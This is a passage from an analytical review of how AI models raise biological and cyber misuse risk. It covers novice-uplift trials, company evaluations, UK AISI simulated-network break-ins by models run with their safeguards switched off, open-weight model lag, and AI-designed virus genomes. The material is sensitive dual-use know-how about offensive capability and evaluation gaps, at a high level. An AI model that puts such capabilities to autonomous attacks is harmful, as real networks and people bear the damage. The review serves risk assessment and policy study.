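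On one of the eight sets of tasks, models did not help. The researchers had given both groups the main published paper on the subject, and those with models scored 53% while those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because people already had the paper, they did not need models to find the right source. If so, the models' advantage on other tasks may have come partly from finding public information that people could not find themselves. The explanation is uncertain, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer.

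These results contradict Premise 4. Specialists already knew the answers to the questions, and the comparison group could search the whole internet, yet access to a model made beginners far more accurate. The models did not have to discover anything to have this effect. Whether the gain makes anyone more dangerous depends on whether people can act on the answers.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

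The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual filters for dangerous requests.

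The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that this surprised many experts. In a separate survey, forecasters and specialists had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group.

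Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet-only group would succeed. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group tended to do better on other measures. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped participants moderately, had no effect or hindered them somewhat, but a very large benefit on such a task is unlikely, at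 least with the models of mid-2025.

AISI's internal studies found that beginners with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's description of the institute's trends report. A few beginners in Active Site's trial also succeeded, including five without AI, so AISI's finding can't show that the model made the difference without a comparison group.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

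Beginners using models score much lower than a model working alone, even on written tests. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the best model working alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology, while beginners with models scored 25%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, but a person who does not know the subject may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

This problem gets worse in a laboratory. Specialists write the questions in most biology tests, so the model receives a precise description of the problem in technical language. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the advice makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture, although a picture can show what a beginner can't describe. Participants in that group who used the models more did no better on the one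 task where the researchers could check this.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that models would have helped.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the practical work, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

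Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had actually used in the laboratory and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%). The rate might have been lower if the whole group had made workable choices, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Still, much of what had looked like clumsiness was wrong information, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but their prediction is based on old conversations and still needs to be tested in a trial.

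Current models still have trouble choosing the next experiment in a research project. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to a point where the laboratory had to make that choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, met only 40.8% of the criteria for the next step. Short hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose marks for making a different but sensible choice.

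### Information as one link in a chain

A numerical example makes the sceptics' point about later stages easier to judge. If a project has five steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The table shows how that chance changes when help improves one step or several.

| Chance of success at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3.1% |
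| 90% at one, 50% at the other four | 5.6% |
| 100% at one, 50% at the other four | 6.3% |
| 70% at all five | 16.8% |
| 5% at one, 50% at the other four | 0.3% |

If information is only one step in the project and the model helps with no other step, the sceptics are largely right. Even perfect information only doubles the overall chance of success, and the project still fails about 94% of the time.

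But improving every step modestly raises the chance of overall success far more than nearly perfecting one step. Raising all five steps from 50% to 70% makes overall success more than five times as likely. The claim that information is only one link therefore depends on a model helping only when people gather information. Someone can also ask a model for help with planning, buying equipment, interpreting a result or finding out why something failed.

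A model's effect also depends on which step is weakest. In the last row of the table, one step has only a 5% chance of success. If that step is understanding the subject, and a model raises it to 90%, the overall chance rises from 0.3% to 5.6%, an eighteenfold increase. But suppose the weak step is getting a material that a model cannot supply, and it has a 1% chance. If the model raises the other four steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance rises from 0.06% to 0.24%. The project remains very unlikely to succeed despite the large proportional increase, which illustrates the blocker principle.

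Active Site's trial offers some evidence on how widely a model's help extends. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps within four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. These results are not independent, because people who get past an early step are more likely to reach the later ones. The estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task is the same size as the rise from 50% to 70% in the example, and it would add up to a large effect if it were real and applied independently at every stage. But the AI group completed the core sequence no more often than the other group, and the numbers were too small to show whether such gains accumulate.

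The trial also left out some steps. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Someone starting from nothing would face obstacles that neither group faced.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps is also a simplification, because one person attempts all of them and someone who is good at one is often good at the rest. If half of all people could do every step and the other half could do none, each step would have a 50% success rate and so would the whole project. Multiplying average success rates can therefore greatly understate the most able people's chance of completing the project.

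### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. If so, even a model that could supply everything in print would not remove their main barrier.

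Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a lone extremist who succeeded at technically complex work and past efforts to document difficult laboratory methods. They infer from these that people can put the elements of success into words, so a language model can pass them on. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate.

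Their evidence shows that the models held knowledge that others had called tacit, but not that a beginner could have used it, because no beginner tried to. Active Site's trial, which used newer models, suggests that having a good adviser does not guarantee being able to follow the advice.

The word "tacit" also covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank them from easiest to hardest. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills, and that critics wrongly treat all these skills as one high barrier.

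The laboratory results partly support them. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depended on tacit skill. In Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. But beginners in both studies succeeded without AI, so the results show that the barrier is low, not that models lower it. On Active Site's harder tasks, most people in both groups failed, although wrong advice was part of the reason in the AI group.

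Some tacit knowledge may also be possible to put into words. Götting and his colleagues were surprised when o3 beat most virologists on questions meant to draw on hands-on experience. He suggested to the publication Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of practice to connect so many scattered facts and keep them in mind. A language model can hold those facts without the practice. This would explain why models are good at diagnosing problems, though a person must still fix them by hand.

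### How many people already have the skills

If basic skills are enough, many people must already have them. Jia and colleagues note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. But Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Something other than laboratory skill must usually be missing. If it is specialist knowledge, a model could supply it, but if it is the wish to do harm, a model that answers technical questions would change little. Batalis says the small number of attacks makes it hard to tell which is missing.

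AI Frontiers, by contrast, estimates that there are a few hundred virologists from leading programmes and argues that giving their skills to hundreds of millions of people would raise the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That calculation assumes that anyone with access to a model has the skill, which Active Site's trial contradicts. However, the risk to a society does differ from the hazard from a single user, because even a small increase in each person's chance of success matters more when many more people can try.

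Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about beginners. A trained person already has much of the practical skill and can recognise bad advice, so the obstacles that held back Active Site's beginners would matter less. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much AI would help an expert.

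### What company tests measure

Much of the public evidence on biology comes from tests that AI companies run on their own models before release. Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, reviewed the practices of eight companies in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the published question sets.

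A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that does not know the basics is unlikely to help anyone. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the easier tests resemble a science quiz and even the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out physical skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg therefore treat a high score as a reason for concern, but not as strong evidence that a beginner could make a weapon.

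Companies disclose few details of their other tests, partly to avoid publishing dangerous information. In its planning trial, for example, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk. It reported that group's score as 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is impossible if the maximum score is 100%. There may be a good explanation, but Anthropic did not publish the scoring rules needed to find it. Companies also have a reason to test lightly, since a worrying result can delay a product or force them to add safeguards.

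Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. The company had said only that it could no longer rule out a serious danger, and the tests supported that, though they would not have supported a claim that the danger was real. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but Ho and Berg warn that they can still mislead. A trial that provides equipment an attacker would struggle to get may exaggerate the model's contribution, while one whose participants have less time and motivation than an attacker may understate it.

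The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, describes one of the most recent company trials, though the trial was too small to settle much. Two groups of ten beginners wrote plans for a hypothetical project with a dangerous virus. One group used Reflection's new model, Beam, and the other used Kimi K3, an existing model. There was no internet-only group, so the trial could not measure uplift as other studies define it, only whether Beam was more helpful than a model people could already use.

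Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. This is evidence against the idea that any beginner with a 2026 model can produce a workable plan. But the difference between the groups depends on the three people who scored above zero, and Reflection acknowledges that it was not statistically significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

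## Hacking ability in general-purpose models

Researchers can measure hazard most directly in computer security. Biology studies usually have to stop at a written plan or a harmless stand-in for part of the work, but a security test can give a model a whole simulated network and record whether it breaks in. By the end of 2026, the best general-purpose models could break into a well-protected simulated network without human help. The AI-assisted attacks that British officials saw that autumn were much less original than these break-ins.

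### From small gains to complete attacks

In September 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, about the most immediate risks from language models. According to the transcript, *Large language models* (2023), his company saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the incidents it dealt with, though it had heard of criminals using AI for fraud, such as fake emails and cloned voices. In the company's own research, models made attackers slightly more efficient and perhaps let them do "some small thing they could not previously do". Anley judged the overall increase in risk small to moderate, but still thought it worth watching because ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had already made the background risk much higher.

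Another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, although many research groups were making rapid progress. A serious attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, so an attacker needs to be able to make and carry out such plans.

The Decoder, an AI news site, describes a Lyptus Research study of models' progress on 291 security tasks. The study rated each model by the longest tasks it could manage, measured by the time a person would need to do them. That time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024.

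These figures also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use during a task. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. A test with a small budget can therefore make a model look much less dangerous than it is.

### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

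Each challenge tests only one skill, so AISI also builds simulated company networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting only complete attacks therefore made a moderate improvement look like a new ability.

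In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network much harder to attack than The Last Ones. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

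The table shows how many attempts ended in a complete attack. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the news site gentic.news, and the one for the later version of Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder.

| Model | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
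| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts per model, the differences between 2, 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its two successors. The attack also became faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

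These results are also evidence against premise 3, which holds that a model has no know-how that all its sources lacked. Constantin reports that, besides reusing known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI had not seen models do this in its networks before. Many of the techniques may have been familiar, but the models had no published solution to repeat.

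Familiarity with known flaws still seems to help. According to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the perfect score may reflect what the model had read about the older flaws, although the newer ones may also be harder. A model that could only repeat published attacks would probably have scored far below 39% on such recent flaws.

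### Conditions that made the tests easier

AISI switched off the models' security safeguards, so its results measure capability rather than what the public versions would agree to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model extra access to the network. No security team was watching, either.

The lack of a security team could matter a great deal. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, only 19% of attacks would finish unnoticed, even if the attacker made no technical mistakes. In AISI's earlier networks, models also were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

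*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at other hacking skills. Average success on short tests of network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 85% to 100% on tests of finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on tests of evasion. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

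Irregular's scores also help explain the jump on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the separate skills, but it never completed the attack. Modest gains in those skills, perhaps with better planning, were enough to raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. An evaluator who looked only at the short tests might have expected a small change.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's security capability "High". It reserves "Critical" for models that can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or that can devise and carry out new strategies against such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at its launch, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. Both conditions require a model to produce something new to the world, which would be impossible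 if premise 3 were true.

### General gains or deliberate training

This record supports the view that hazard rises with general capability only to the extent that the models' hacking skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning. Such gains would make better models more hazardous even if developers didn't intend it. If the skill came from deliberate training in hacking, the hazard is partly the developer's choice, because they could build an equally capable model without that training.

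AISI thinks hacking skill is emerging from general gains, according to gentic.news. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the recent improvement is not limited to one model family. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came from different companies in the same month and did about equally well. This would be a surprising coincidence if the skill depended on one company's special training, although both companies could have trained for it.

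The models that lead in security also tend to lead elsewhere. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the best model in software engineering, science and professional work as well as in security. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with 169 points. Both also scored 171 on a security version of the index, ahead of the other models they list. The overlap makes sense because someone who can work out why a large program fails has much of the skill needed to find a weakness in it.

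Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, appear to trail the best closed models by more in security than in general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January at four months. In October, it put the lag in security at six to seven months. If hacking skill simply followed general ability, the two lags should be about the same. Leading companies may have done extra security training that developers of open models had not matched. But Epoch AI measured the lags at different times, and some of the security scores rest on only a few tests.

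The evidence therefore favours general gains in capability as the main source of models' hacking ability, though deliberate training may also have contributed. It supports the claim that hazard has risen along with general capability. But it is a poor guide to how much of the rise came from scale alone, because it compares successive models from several companies.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

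On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

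This fits premise 3, since the attacks used only know-how already available from existing sources. But it does not show that models have no new know-how to offer. Attackers have little need for new methods while old ones still work, and many of them used cheap open models that are less capable than the models that broke into Zero Energy.

The same finding counts against premise 4, which holds that only new know-how adds hazard. Suppose an attack succeeds against one target in 200 and each success earns a criminal $10,000, so that an attempt is worth $50 on average. If an attempt takes $100 worth of a skilled person's time, the criminal loses money. If a model does the work for $10, he gains an average of $40 per attempt and has a reason to try thousands of targets, even though he has learned nothing new. If ordinary precautions then reduce the success rate to one in 2,000, an attempt is worth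 only $5 and he loses money again.

A defender of premise 4 could object that some of these criminals would have attacked anyway and only changed their tools. This is reasonable, because a rise in AI-assisted attacks does not imply an equal rise in total attacks. But the objection does not apply to experiments that measure what a model adds.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes one such experiment at Epoch AI. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, security fixes that the developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Turning public fixes into attacks before users receive the update takes skilled work, which the model did cheaply. Even under 1a3orn's principle of substitution, this adds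 to the danger, because most people could not easily have done the same without the model.

### How far open-weight models trail

A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones therefore indicates how long defenders have before an ability that a few companies control becomes available to everyone.

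Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the security index in October 2026, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar estimate in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, matched closed models released four months before it on tests of single skills. On The Last Ones, a test of a long attack, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had fewer tests of long attacks, so it considered that comparison weaker.

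Open models can also be much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, did about as well on three new networks as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. On one of them, a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). Neither model broke into Zero Energy.

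The hazard from open models can grow even if they stay a fixed time behind closed ones, because they keep improving too. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research found, a model that stays six months behind the best can manage tasks about half as long, and that length doubles just as fast. Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the current level of the best closed models in 2027.

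### The case that defenders gain

A model that finds a flaw for an attacker could also find it for the software's owner. For this reason, in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic. Flaws that the software's makers did not know about are new knowledge, so this work is further evidence against premise 3.

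The head start lasted about five months. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They wrote that its release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but a US government testing centre had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in security at the time.

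A head start helps defenders more if attackers later find the same flaws. Suppose defenders fix 80% of the flaws in a program. If attackers then find ten flaws at random, there is only an 11% chance that defenders have already fixed all ten. But attackers who use a similar model will tend to find the same flaws the defenders' model found, so many of them will already be fixed. This advantage shrinks when attackers get a better model than the one the defenders used.

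Defenders also have to deliver each fix to everyone who uses the software, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before users have installed it. The practical limit on defense may be people's time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert describes a wave of serious flaw disclosures in October 2026 that some called "Black October", and cites a report that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were under strain. Lambert sees this as the system working, since more people were now repairing software, but doesn't expect the number of newly found flaws to level off for a long time.

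## General models compared with specialised biological tools

Some people who accept that AI could create new biological dangers expect them to come from small specialised models, not from large general ones. If they are right, the growth of general models matters less in biology than in computer security. Specialised models have produced the clearest examples of working biology that did not exist before. But general models are learning to operate specialised ones, so the two hazards are becoming harder to treat separately.

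### Sandbrink's distinction

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished language models from biological design tools. Language models such as GPT-4 explain existing knowledge and help people apply it, so he expected them mainly to increase the number of people who could cause known kinds of harm. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological material. He expected them mainly to help people who already have skill and resources, and to make the worst possible harm more severe.

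| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | A few people can do large-scale harm of known kinds | More people can do harm of known kinds |
| With design tools | A few people can do worse harm than before | More people can do this worse harm |

A general language model draws on published knowledge, so it can give advice that is new to the user but already known to others. A specialised biological design tool can generate a design that may be new to science, but it cannot explain how to put that design to use.

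Sandbrink did not think the division would last. He expected language models to let people use design tools in ordinary language and to help them turn designs into physical material. He thought language models with extra training on biological data might eventually become the most powerful design tools. The claim that new dangers can come only from specialised models therefore goes further than his. He also described the risks from both kinds of AI as "still largely speculative" and called for studies comparing AI with the internet.

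### What design tools do and why they can be small

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Some specialised tools predict the shape from the order. Others propose a protein with a desired shape, estimate the effect of a mutation, or generate longer stretches of DNA. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, according to Transformer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers used models trained on protein sequences to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the Covid-19 pandemic.

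Specialised biological models can be small because they have much less to learn than general models. They don't have to learn grammar, history or programming, and their data uses small alphabets, with four letters for DNA and 20 standard amino acids for proteins. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A biological model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A general model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶, or 200,000 times as many. Some biological models are much larger than this example, so the gap is often smaller.

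If a small model can be hazardous, training compute is a poor guide to hazard when comparing different kinds of model. For this reason, a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But the existence of small hazardous models does not support the argument that larger general models only average what is already known.

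### Doubts about the tools

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that biological tools pose limited danger. They noted that AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes work less well in drug design than shapes measured in a laboratory. AlphaFold has learned patterns but almost no physics or chemistry, so it cannot account for conditions such as temperature or acidity. Using a design, like using written advice, also takes laboratory skill and materials, which limits the danger mainly to governments and other sophisticated users.

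Data are scarce too, because biological measurements are expensive and companies keep many of them private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expected these tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI. They knew of no case of anyone using one to cause real harm.

Sandbrink also expected design tools to help experts most. The need for skill is a good reason to think that few people could misuse the tools, but it does not limit how much harm those few could do. The evidence about AlphaFold comes from drug design, which is a demanding use. A prediction too rough for that purpose may still be a helpful first guess for a laboratory that can test many guesses.

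The number of specialised biological tools has also grown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. These counts don't show that any of the tools works well, but a result from 2025 is evidence that at least one does.

### Virus genomes designed by AI

In September 2025, a team led from Stanford University reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The journal Science published the work in August 2026. The team used Evo, a family of models that learn from DNA much as language models learn from text.

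Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the researchers' own account, reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested in the laboratory produced working viruses. Each of the 16 had between 67 and 392 mutations compared with its closest natural relative. Thirteen contained mutations that appear in no known natural sequence.

This is further evidence against premise 3, since none of Evo's sources contained these genomes. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* points out that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones, which a defender of the premise could cite in reply. But a genome can be very similar to a working one and still fail, because a single bad mutation can disable a virus. If each random mutation had a 5% chance of doing so, a virus with 67 of them would have about a 3% chance of working, and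 one with 392 about two chances in a billion. Evo must have learned a good deal about which changes a virus can tolerate. Some of the changes may occur in other natural viruses, in which case they had already survived natural selection separately.

These differences let mixtures of the new viruses kill bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus. This could eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The Arc Institute's account mentions three resistant strains, while CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, a news report on the published paper, mentions two.

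The work also needed experts. About 94% of the designs failed, and the team had to test them to find the ones that worked. This fits Sandbrink's expectation that design tools would extend what skilled people can do. Evo is specialised compared with a chatbot, but it is not narrow in every sense, because it learned from a wide range of genomes and can also design single proteins.

### The researchers' precautions

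The team used only harmless laboratory strains of bacteria and kept its equipment inside a containment area. The 16 viruses infected two closely related strains and did not grow on six others. According to The New York Times (2026), the researchers also gave Evo no data about viruses that infect humans or similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi.

The researchers say that Evo therefore cannot generate human viruses. The published evidence is a little weaker than that. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that the model performed poorly in tests on proteins from human viruses, which does not show that it is unable to generate the viruses. Still, the approach makes sense, because Peppin and colleagues expected a shortage of data to hold these tools back, and the Evo team deliberately created one.

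Nobody knows how well this safeguard will work as models improve. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that it is unclear whether a model needs data about a particular virus or could work out what it needs from a more general collection of genomes. Guarding against a model that could do the latter would be much harder. Evo is openly available, and others have already adapted it to new tasks, so its developers cannot ensure that later users take the same care.

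These precautions were largely voluntary. In July 2026, the US government issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that did not specifically address AI-driven research, according to Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026). In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised the team's care and argued that nobody should use such data to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The team answered such concerns by saying that people need tools like Evo to fight natural diseases and that developers can build safety checks into AI, Stanford University (2026) reports.

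### Whether narrow models outperform general ones

If specialised models were always better in their own fields, a general model would add little there. Peppin and colleagues wrote that developers still had trouble getting general models to outperform specialised ones, but neither of the two 2024 papers they cited supports this claim well.

The first is *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024). They compared seven medical language models, and two medical models that also interpret images, with the general models they were built from. Developers had made each medical model by training a general model further on medical material, so the two models in each comparison had the same size and design. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look worse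 than it is.

When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical language models did significantly better than the general ones in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied with them in the rest. The general models therefore did at least as well in most comparisons, the opposite of what Peppin and colleagues cited the paper to show. Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already have learned much of the medical material during their original training. Their study covered only questions with fixed answers, so it does not show which kind of model would be better at tasks such as advising a patient.

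The second paper, *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024), compares large models built for a whole field with simpler models trained for a single task in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series data. The large models had not surpassed the simpler ones in any of the three fields. This result favours narrow models, but the large models were also specialised, so the study did not test general-purpose language models.

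Newer comparisons give mixed results, partly because they test different things. Some test whether extra medical training improves a given model, and it often does. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a medical model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 53.3% of questions from a US medical licensing test, 6.8 percentage points more than a general model of the same size. *Medmarks* (2026) likewise found that medical versions beat their original models on most of its tests. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter model understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident.

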